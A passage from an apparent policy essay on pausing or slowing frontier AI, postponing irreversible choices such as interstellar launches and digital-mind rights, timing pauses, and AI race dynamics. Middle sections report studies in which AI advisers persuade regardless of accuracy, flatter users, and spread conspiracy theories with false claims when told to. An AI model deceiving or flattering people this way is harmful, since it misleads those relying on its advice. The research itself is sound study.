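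A year or two might still be enough time to prepare for a longer slowdown. The equipment for checking on rival data centres would take about that long to develop, and governments can't agree to a deal like Plan A without it. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones, he expects this to slow China down too. The US could use that time to build the monitoring equipment and negotiate, then ask for a decade-long slowdown once it could check that China was keeping its side of the deal.

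## Postponing only the decisions that cannot be undone

Plan A restrains all of frontier AI to gain time before a few permanent decisions. Governments could instead let AI and the rest of the economy continue and postpone only those decisions. Scientists would keep developing medicines and companies would keep building factories, but nobody could send a self-copying probe to another star until people had worked out who should own the stars.

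Postponing only irreversible decisions would remove most of Bostrom's case for haste, which depends on the people who would die waiting for better medicine. A ban on interstellar probes wouldn't delay any medicine. Its main drawback is the galaxies we would miss by waiting, a tiny loss by his own 2003 estimate.

Ord wants humanity to be confident in the broad shape of its aims before each potentially irreversible step. Because this standard applies to each step separately, a ten-year mining licence would need much less thought than a constitution for the galaxy. He would limit binding international constraints to the minimum needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. He also suggests ways to make a dangerous choice harder without ruling it out forever, such as delaying people's ability to make it or requiring a large supermajority.

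Ord's standard doesn't specify whose confidence counts. Many Europeans who colonised the Americas were very confident about what they were spreading. Requiring a supermajority would partly solve this, because people with rival views would have to agree that humanity was ready.

### Why settlers might spread mistakes

*For A Deep Reflection* defends a version of Ord's idea and applies it mainly to space. The essay accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, and argues only for stopping private actors from transforming the universe without a plan. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, just as settlers today might take factory farming.

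A mistake in ethical theory could be just as costly. The author's example is a dispute about how to value a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level view counts only how far each person is above or below some threshold c:

totalism: w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …

critical-level view: (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + (w₃ − c) + …

Suppose settlers create a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and the critical level is 2. This is a gain of a trillion units under totalism but a loss of a trillion under the critical-level view. Settlers who chose the wrong theory could make the universe worse by filling galaxies with people.

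This argument is meant to work even if morality isn't objective. Someone who thinks beauty is a matter of taste would still plan carefully before trying to make the universe beautiful.

A reader objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience. If each step had a 95% chance of being sound, a twenty-step argument would have only a 36% chance. The reader wanted people to reflect while they expanded, so that they could learn by trying things. This is a good argument against stopping all change. But people couldn't end a failed experiment that was copying itself across the galaxy, and they can try most new ways of living on Earth, where they can end the ones that fail.

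### Which steps to hold back

*The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book by a philosopher who goes by Caleb online, offers a test for what to postpone. People shouldn't take a step now if all of these are true:

- nobody could effectively reverse it
- it carries a real risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can say how large
- nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe yet
- people could take the step later without losing comparable benefits

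Caleb, who is mainly concerned with preventing suffering, would hold back three kinds of mission: sending microbes to seed life around other stars, founding independent colonies that could expand further, and launching machines that build copies of themselves. Most activity inside the Solar System could continue.

The farther a probe has to travel, the longer people have to reverse the decision to launch it. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take about 10.1 years to reach a star ten light-years away. A message telling it to stop would take ten years, so people would have to send it within 37 days of the launch. If the probe were heading for the Andromeda galaxy, they would have about 25,000 years. But a country racing for territory would have a good reason to build a probe that couldn't be stopped remotely.

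Settling other stars would also make it harder for people to agree on anything, partly because Earth would wait 20 years for an answer from a colony ten light-years away. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, humanity could find it far more difficult to ban a dangerous weapon or agree to a period of reflection.

The last condition in Caleb's test is the easiest to dispute. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests that humanity might need to take some irreversible steps, such as colonising space, to become safe. A moratorium would then block one route to safety. Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, accepts that humanity has a duty in principle to settle space to survive, but argues that settlements won't be an effective way to ensure survival for the foreseeable future. This supports waiting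 for now, but the argument would weaken if AI soon made it possible to build a colony that could survive without Earth, although such a colony could be inside the Solar System.

A country that waits alone might also lose a star system to one that doesn't wait. The test therefore supports a shared moratorium more strongly than a unilateral one.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises another drawback: a ban on interstellar settlement would eventually limit resources. How soon depends on how fast energy use grows. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, which is a tiny share of the Sun's output. If energy use grew by 3% a year, an ordinary rate, it would take about 1,000 years to match the Sun's whole output. If it doubled every year, it would take 44 years. A moratorium lasting centuries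 would therefore sacrifice little at 3% growth, but with yearly doubling, people would probably press to end it within a lifetime.

### What space law already forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. It also bans military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a company can't legally avoid these rules by acting on its own.

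But the treaty doesn't forbid settlement or interstellar launches, and it leaves every country free to explore and use space. A country could probably cover an asteroid with factories without claiming the asteroid, and it would still own the factories. If it expected to interfere harmfully with other countries' activities, it would have to consult them first, but they couldn't veto its plans.

The treaty also doesn't settle who owns metal that a company takes from an asteroid. A 2015 US law lets American companies keep what they extract, on the view that extraction isn't a claim to territory.

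Governments could try to add a moratorium to the treaty, but an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. Any country can also leave a year after giving notice. The country most able to settle space could therefore refuse the amendment or withdraw from the treaty.

### A moratorium or claims that expire

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests several ways to restrict the use of space resources, from an outright ban to a requirement that countries get UN approval first. The rules could be temporary, or start only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The paper also suggests requiring a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the Solar System. Governments might not object to this, according to the paper, partly because space lawyers give the issue little attention.

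The 1% trigger might come too late. From there, the space economy would need fewer than seven doublings to match Earth's present economy. That would take less than seven years if it doubled every year, or about 20 months if it doubled every three months. Governments would therefore need to agree on the rules well before the trigger.

The 1979 Moon Agreement tried something similar. Its members promised to set up rules for lunar mining when mining was about to become feasible, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a more encouraging example. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the treaty froze their claims without deciding who was right. Nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. But no country has had much to gain from breaking this rule, whereas an early lead in space could make one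 country more powerful than all the others.

Another option is to allow mining but make each claim expire. For example, a company might have the right to mine an asteroid for ten years, after which other countries could compete for it. But if the company's industry doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times bigger when the claim ended, and the company would keep its equipment. Governments could deal with this by limiting how much a company extracts as well as how long it can mine.

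Expiring claims would do little good around other stars. If settlers ten light-years away refused to leave, and defenders there do have the advantage, nobody could remove them. Expiring claims are therefore more useful inside the Solar System, and interstellar missions need a moratorium.

MacAskill's proposed convention could delay the taking of space resources even if it couldn't slow AI. Companies already earn a lot from AI but nothing from mining asteroids, so governments would have less to give up. They also don't yet know who would win a race for space, and the winner would have little reason to share afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, before the winner is known, a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything.

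If AI development continued, though, one country could become strong enough to ignore the agreement. The paper argues that a clear legal ban would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. The ban wouldn't help much if they waited until that country was already stronger than they were.

### Digital minds

Delaying space settlement leaves the stars unclaimed, so people can still choose later. But if a government delays deciding the legal status of digital minds (AI systems or simulated people that might be conscious), companies can treat them as property in the meantime, because they have no legal rights by default.

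That could make the eventual decision harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects some companies to build AI companions that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. Developers would also have reasons to train AI systems to deny being conscious or to say they want to serve people. The paper compares this to breeding chickens to grow as fast as possible. After ten years, businesses might depend on billions of these systems, and asking the systems how they felt would reveal very little.

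Granting full rights could be equally hard to reverse. If every copy of an AI had a vote, an AI that doubled its copies every day would outnumber humans in 33 days. The copies could then vote down any attempt to take their votes away. Property rights would take longer to become hard to reverse, but AI systems could eventually become rich enough to protect them.

Governments could instead adopt temporary rules that leave the question open. The paper suggests that digital minds should be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say when they want to leave their circumstances. It also suggests considering a ban on simulating living people without their consent. These rules would give digital minds some protection without giving them votes. Companies could also store systems instead of deleting them, so that people could restart them if deletion later seemed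 wrong.

But even limited protections could hinder AI safety research. If researchers had to respect an AI's refusal to take part in a test, they might miss signs that it was dangerous. A ban on creating digital minds would avoid this conflict, but nobody knows which systems are conscious. To be sure of covering every conscious system, governments might have to ban most advanced AI, which would amount to the general pause they were trying to avoid.

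### Who writes the list

Whether people can reverse a step often depends on who has power later. A parliament could cancel a company's mining rights next year, but perhaps not once the company has built most of the world's industry. Caleb expects activity within the Solar System to be easier to govern, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats it as a way for one country to dominate the rest. A list based on Caleb's view could permit the step the paper warns about.

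Countries would also have selfish reasons to disagree about which steps are irreversible. A country with few rockets might call asteroid mining irreversible, while one with many might call it ordinary business. Since delaying a step usually does less harm than taking it too early, governments could let a third of countries add a step to the list of postponed decisions and require a majority to remove it. However, a minority could then use the list to hold back its rivals.

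Even a good list could miss changes that can be reversed individually but not together, which is part of the criticism in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. A country might issue a thousand small mining licences and be able to cancel any one of them, but depend too heavily on the industry to cancel them all. A limit on each country's total share of space resources would help. Ord considers a similar approach to existential risk, in which humanity keeps to a strict budget for the total across all future centuries.

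Gradual changes in culture and values are much harder to count or limit. If governments tried to prevent those too, they would again have to control most of ordinary life. Governments that postpone only selected decisions have to accept that some lasting changes will happen without anyone choosing them.

### How much countries would have to coordinate

Hanson, a strong critic of the long reflection, argues that preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would take a world government with far more intrusive powers than are needed to prevent a few exceptional dangers such as nuclear war. But he accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few limited areas for a time, which leaves room for something like selective postponement.

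Interstellar launches are probably the easiest step to police now. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the world uses in about eight hours, which would be hard to hide. Reaching a tenth of the speed of light, though, would take about 1,200 times less energy. If industry spread through the Solar System, inspectors would have many more places to watch, and a secret launch would use a much smaller share of the available energy. The Outer Space Treaty lets countries inspect each other's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies if they allow visits in return, but this doesn't cover spacecraft travelling between them. A single missed launch could defeat the moratorium, because the probe could copy itself.

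Rules on digital minds would be harder to enforce than a moratorium on interstellar launches, because a digital mind could run on computers that look like any others. Inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing, as they would under a general halt to AI development. Choosing a ban on digital minds over a general halt would therefore save governments much less effort than choosing a moratorium on interstellar launches.

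## When to pause, and how far AI advice could shorten the reflection

Governments that agree to stop something, whether all frontier AI or only interstellar launches, still have to choose when. If people will accept only one short pause, starting too early could waste it. If governments wait too long, the AI systems meant to help people reflect may already be influencing their views.

Wei Dai raised the question of when to pause in April 2026, in the EA Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. MacAskill wants a pause once AI reaches human level. Dai was surprised that someone so worried about humanity missing the best futures didn't want to stop immediately.

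### Pause now or in two years

Dai argues that the early stages of AI offer many chances to improve the long-term future, but that these are lost for good as AI advances because so few people are working on them. During a pause, researchers could study how philosophical reasoning works and how to make AI better at it. They could press AI companies to consider building systems that aim to do good while remaining unsure what is good, and look for ways to make such systems safe. They could also recruit more people to work on these problems before development resumed. Dai hopes that the first human-level AIs would then be competent, critical advisers, whereas without this work they might just do whatever people seemed to want.

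Davidson replied that AI could speed up all of this work enormously, so a pause might do ten times as much good if it came when AI was capable enough to help. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. MacAskill's convention, which experts would call as an intelligence explosion begins, follows similar reasoning. Davidson described his view as very tentative. He also supports efforts to bring a pause closer, because arguing about the exact date could prevent any pause from happening.

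He thinks willingness to pause is limited and should be used when it will do the most good. This makes sense if irresponsible developers catch up during every pause, or if people alive today are impatient for the medicine that AI could provide.

Suppose a pause now does one unit of good and the same pause in two years does ten. If people can have only one, waiting is better as long as the later pause is more than a tenth as likely to happen as the earlier one. For example, if governments would certainly pause today but had only a 20% chance of pausing in two years, waiting would do two units of good on average, compared with one for pausing now.

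The factor of ten is a guess, and it depends on AI being good at philosophy and strategy by then, which Dai doubts. But this doubt alone doesn't favour an early pause, because people with useless AI advisers could still think for themselves during a later one, although they would have lost some opportunities by then. Dai needs a stronger claim, either that the AI of two years from now would make people's thinking worse or that an early pause would lead to better AI, and he makes both claims.

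### One pause or several

Dai asked why there should be only one pause, since the first could create the institutions and the precedent for a second. He would end the first pause only when researchers had worked out how to build AIs that are aligned and competent at philosophy and strategy, which would make any later pause easier and more productive. He accepts that if people have the willpower for just one short pause, it's unclear when they should use it.

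Davidson agreed that an early pause could make a later one more likely, but thought it could also do the opposite if people saw nothing concretely useful come out of it. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023. Bostrom also warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. He thinks even a failed campaign for a pause could make a later one less likely, because the people who gave the warning lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

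With the same invented numbers, an early pause gains one unit directly, plus another for every ten percentage points it adds to the chance of a later pause.

| Chance of the later pause, starting from 50% | Direct gain from the early pause | Effect through the later pause | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises to 60% | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Falls to 45% | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Falls to 30% | 1 | −2 | −1 |

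So an early pause could discourage people a little and still be worth having. It would be a mistake only if it lowered the chance of the later pause by more than ten percentage points. Dai would add that the first pause could also make the second one more useful. If it raised the value of the later pause from 10 units to 14 and left its chance at 50%, the expected gain would be another two units.

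The case for an early pause depends heavily on whether that first pause produces something politicians can see. Equipment for inspecting rival data centres would be a visible result, and engineers could build it without superhuman AI. A month of research on the nature of philosophical reasoning probably wouldn't produce anything as visible. However, governments could fund the inspection equipment without a pause, so its value only partly supports pausing early.

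The comparison with GPT-4 also gets weaker as AI improves. Researchers who stopped in 2023 would have had a system that could do little of the work they were worried about. By 2026 they had much more to study, because AI systems could out-argue champion debaters. Davidson doubts that today's AI can match human philosophers and strategists, but he thinks it is getting closer.

### A pause or a slowdown of the same length

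Developers could also spread the same delay over a longer period. Suppose human-level AI is two years away at full speed, and governments are willing to delay it by one year. They could stop development for 12 months, or let it continue at two-thirds of its normal speed for three years. The pause would give researchers an extra 12 months with one system and no extra time with the others. The slowdown would make each stage 50% longer, so researchers would have three months with a new kind of system instead of two.

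Davidson expects the slowdown to be better than the pause for the same total delay, because researchers could fix safety problems as they appeared and keep making AI better at philosophy. The pause is better if most of the useful work can happen at one known stage. Bostrom assumes there is such a stage, and that it comes once developers have a system they could deploy.

A slowdown near the end would get some of both advantages. If the last three months of progress happened at a fifth of the normal speed, they would take 15 months, again adding a year. Researchers would have most of that year with systems close to human level, and could still see new problems emerge. But they would have to recognise that the last three months had begun.

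Bostrom also worries that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, and people would have no experience living with the systems in between. A slowdown makes such a jump less likely.

A slowdown would be harder to verify than a short joint pause. For a pause, Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check that the largest American and Chinese AI centres were idle. During a slowdown the computers would still be running, so inspectors would have to find out what they were being used for. Two governments that distrust each other might therefore manage a short pause years before they could manage a slowdown.

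### How AI could shorten the reflection

The best time for a pause also depends on how much thinking people can do during it. In Forethought's bootstrapping essay, MacAskill says the reflection could take anywhere from months to thousands of years, depending on how far people defer to AI advisers.

In Plan A, AIs eventually think about 100 times faster than people, so one AI would do about eight years of human thinking in a month. A debate that would take humans 10,000 years would take these AIs a century. Adding more AIs helps with work they can divide up, such as testing a theory on a million different cases, but nobody can answer an objection before someone has thought of it. The AIs could finish in six months only if the longest chain of replies would take people 50 years or less. Nobody knows how long that chain is, so six months may well be enough.

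People would then have to decide what to do with the results. If a billion AIs each wrote one 500-word page, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 11,000 years to read them all. Insisting on checking everything could therefore bring back the original timescale.

Most people don't insist on this in other areas. Patients, for example, accept treatments without reading the trials. A hundred thousand readers who trusted each other's reports could share those pages and finish in about six weeks. A society could likewise accept AI conclusions on some questions, check a sample of others and reserve a few for everyone to think through. The reflection might then take years or decades, depending on how much people reserved. But patients can rely on doctors partly because trials show which treatments work, and philosophers have no comparable test.

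### Why AI may become persuasive before it becomes right

Fin Moorhouse, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote part of its *Better Futures* series, sees no strong reason why AI couldn't reason about morality as people do. But in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he takes seriously the worry that it will only seem to, while telling people what they want to hear. Developers find it much easier to train a skill when they have plenty of uncontroversial right answers, as in programming, where they can run the code to see if it works. They have no such test for a theory of which beings matter morally, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. If they rely on human approval instead, they may reward whatever the raters find convincing.

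Dai has warned about this for years. Training AI takes huge amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy and long-term strategy have neither. He expects AI to speed up mathematics, technology and the manipulation of people more than philosophy. People would then face new moral problems faster than AI could help solve them. He thinks AI could also slow philosophy down by inventing plausible bad arguments or by convincing people that their own bad ideas are good.

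Davidson is more optimistic because philosophy requires only thinking, while scientists have to wait for experiments. He expects AI to accelerate philosophy less than mathematics and coding, but more than science and technology. He also thinks AI systems have been pretty good at philosophy and strategy so far. Neither this impression nor Dai's pessimistic forecast settles the matter. The lack of experiments supports both views, because philosophers avoid the delays chemists face but can't use experiments to find their errors, as chemists can.

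Dai argues that honest AI assistants wouldn't remove the problem, because a philosophical debate grows exponentially as each argument draws several replies, which draw replies of their own. If every argument has three replies, ten rounds produce about 89,000 arguments. At five minutes each, a person could read them all in under four working years. Twenty rounds would take over 200,000 working years. A billion AIs, each working 100 times faster than a person, would get only about 23 rounds further than that person in the same time.

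Nobody needs to read every branch, but choosing the right ones takes judgement, and Dai thinks AI may lack it. Human philosophers who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions. He expects many people to be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions for them, especially if new technology keeps raising urgent questions. He would rather people first made AI good at philosophy, or made themselves smarter.

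Dai complains that very few professional philosophers work on alignment, and compares this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. If the field is that small, hiring could add research labour more easily than a pause. Doubling the number of researchers would add as much labour as doubling the time, but it wouldn't give them longer to notice their mistakes. Dai also points out that philosophers have no settled theory of ethics to offer.

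### Experiments on AI persuasion

Evidence about AI's persuasiveness is much better than evidence about its philosophical judgement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than tailoring the message to the listener or using a bigger model. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

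*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a human or AI persuader, usually for about 14 minutes. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

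| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's extra effect, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

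The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

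AI could shorten the reflection by supplying many arguments quickly, but that is also what made it persuasive regardless of accuracy. Delegates at a convention could require their AI advisers to write short, slow replies, but then they would lose much of the time they had hoped to save. A better compromise might be to let the AIs work quickly among themselves and limit only what they send to the delegates, though the delegates would still depend on the AIs to choose what to include.

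The experiments may overstate the danger to delegates. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers told the AI to persuade them. Delegates would have staff, opponents and time to check what the AI told them. AI's advantage was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for a one-month convention, where delegates might vote the same week they talk to the AI.

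### Flattery and the truth

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI has an advantage when it argues for the truth. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory. An ordinary version of GPT-4o that was free to lie raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. Fact-checking found that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

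Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory more favorably, finding its arguments stronger and its manner less adversarial. This is possibly because they had picked theories they found partly believable, so this AI confirmed their suspicions. If so, the result is some evidence for the worry about sycophancy, AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Developers who trained advisers on such ratings would reward the ones that misled people.

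Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments helped a great deal. It then raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against them. The share of its claims in favour of a theory that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. After a second conversation, in which the AI admitted the deception and rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

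Both remedies work only if someone can tell which claims are false. GPT-4o could usually do this for conspiracy theories, and the researchers could check its work against published facts. Delegates debating whether an AI's happiness counts as much as a person's could not check most of the argument against facts. They could still correct an adviser that misreported the science or contradicted itself, but they might miss the most important mistakes.

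### Which questions can wait

If AI becomes a good adviser, people should leave many questions until then, as *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends. It roughly guesses that the capacity for research on AI strategy will be 100 times greater in about five years, although the increase could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. Work today on a question that will get so much attention later would add little.

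One reader calculated that a 50% chance of AI doing vastly more work on a question in time roughly halves the value of working on it today. A 90% chance cuts that value to about a tenth. The reader thought people could rarely be more than 90% confident of this, partly because AI might become good at engineering well before it became good at philosophy. That leaves a reason to do some work on the largest questions now.

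People can't postpone a question if they need the answer before AI advice can help. The following table applies this test to some of the decisions a pause or convention would deal with.

| Question | Can it wait? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How should people divide up other galaxies? | Yes, if nobody launches first | Later thinkers will know more and lose almost nothing by waiting |
| What laws should govern superintelligent AI agents? | Mostly | Nobody yet knows what the agents will be like |
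| How should companies treat AI that may be conscious? | Partly | Temporary protections could stop bad habits from becoming permanent |
| Which checks on power will fail once AI replaces officials and soldiers? | No | Someone could seize power before better advice is available |
| How can people recognise good AI advice? | No | They need to know before they rely on it |

Some practical work can't wait either, because it takes time however clever the planners are. Engineers have to build and test inspection equipment, and governments have to form coalitions. The essay also recommends early work on basic concepts, because AI may learn to do research within an existing framework before it can devise a better one.

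The last question in the table is the best argument for Dai's side. People can't settle whether to trust AI philosophers by asking an AI, since a persuasive bad adviser would recommend itself. But researchers can start studying the question now, with or without a pause, and they don't need to know the right answers to philosophical questions to do so. They could copy the design of the conspiracy experiments and tell an AI adviser to argue for a moral conclusion with half the participants and against it with the rest. If both groups came to agree with what they heard, delegates would have a good reason not to let that adviser settle the question.

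## Whether governments, companies and the public would wait

Even a well-timed pause would fail if the people who had to wait refused. Governments and companies may fear losing a race, and voters, patients and investors may tire of waiting even when there is no rival.

### Why each side races

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are both close to building superintelligence. Each values winning at 100, losing to the other at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. If both pause to make their AI safer, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and they are equally likely to finish first. If both race, the risk is 40%. If only one races, it finishes first, and the risk is 30%. The table shows each rival's expected value with these invented numbers, with A's listed first.

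| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 54, 54 | 14, 70 |
| A races | 70, 14 | 36, 36 |

A and B would both rather pause together (54 each) than race together (36 each). But if B pauses, A gets 70 by racing, and if B races, A gets 36 by racing and only 14 by pausing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

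Inspectors could change the result. Suppose both sides agree to pause, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating then gives an average of

70(1 − q) + 36q

which is less than 54 if q is above about 47%. So the inspectors could miss half of all cheats and still make cheating a bad bet. But each side has to believe that the inspectors are this good, and that the other side really would start racing again.

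A long lead also changes the result, because the leader may then do better by pausing alone. Suppose A is so far ahead that it would certainly win by racing, again with a 30% risk, for a payoff of 70. If A pauses and still wins, the risk falls to 10% and its payoff rises to 90. If B overtakes it, A's payoff is 14. Pausing alone is then better for A if its chance of staying ahead is more than about 74%.

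The sides might also stop out of fear. If racing alone carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, winning that way would be worth only 50, which is less than the 54 from a joint pause. Neither side would then want to break the pause, even without inspectors. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, sees this as a big difference from nuclear weapons. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that a country's own bombs are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, whereas its AI could turn on it.

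Fear can prevent a race only if both sides share it and know that they do. If A thinks B underestimates the danger, A will expect B to race. A would then get 10 by pausing and, if a joint race had a 60% risk, 24 by racing. So A might race even though it believes racing is very dangerous. Evidence that convinced both governments of the danger could help as much as inspectors.

One option is to make each pause conditional on the others. Fudan University summarises a proposal under which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to verification. The rationale is that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. But one refusal releases everybody from a conditional promise, so laboratories may give up nothing by making it.

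### How much safety a race costs

Real competitors can also cut corners to different degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

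A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

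se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows its own capability, and in the other, all teams know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
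| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that didn't need to cut corners.

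The race is more dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it takes every precaution. This is a reason to worry about close races. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

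The result also complicates the case for inspections. Inspectors who prove that a rival has stopped make a pause more stable, but if they also reveal that the rival is just one month behind, the leader may take fewer safety precautions as soon as the pause ends. Plan A's open research would reveal the gap too, but it would also let each side see how careful the other was being, which the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues mention only in passing that friendlier teams might agree to be safer than the race would otherwise allow.

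The model also assumes that teams judge their own risk correctly. A company that is overconfident about its safety would take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

### Impatience at home

Domestic politics could also end a pause. Any ten-year slowdown would include at least two US presidential elections. If each winner had an 80% chance of keeping the deal, it would survive two elections 64% of the time and three about half the time. The president who signed it would take the blame for lost growth, while a successor might get the credit for avoiding a disaster that voters never saw. China's leaders don't face such elections, but a deal between the two countries would end if either one left.

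People who are dying may have the strongest reason to object to waiting. Bostrom's case for haste is a moral argument on their behalf, but they can also pressure governments directly. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. By 1992 the agency had rules that let it approve some drugs on early evidence. Patients who believed that better AI would cure them could campaign in the same way.

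Still, the AIDS activists could name the drugs they wanted. During a pause on frontier training, nobody could point to a particular cure that the next model would have found, and researchers could keep using existing AI to look for one. Patients would have more reason to protest if governments also restricted the use of AI in medicine.

Investors are the easiest group to observe, because AI companies they had invested in slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training that August even though its investors were already unhappy, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had more than $11.5 billion in revenue that quarter.

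Anthropic's investors seemed relaxed too. The company went public on 19 November 2026 and announced 11 days later that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its share price rose that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay. It adds that investors plainly didn't see six weeks as a large cost.

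Some investors might even welcome a slower race. Each generation of models costs far more than the last, and Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that investors could see a path to profit more easily if companies spent less on racing. The Chinese version of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports his view and that of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who disagrees that the industry should slow down. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train new models, so it would lose orders in a slowdown. This is not evidence of how investors would react to a delay of several years, which could wipe out the growth they paid for.

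### People who would settle for less

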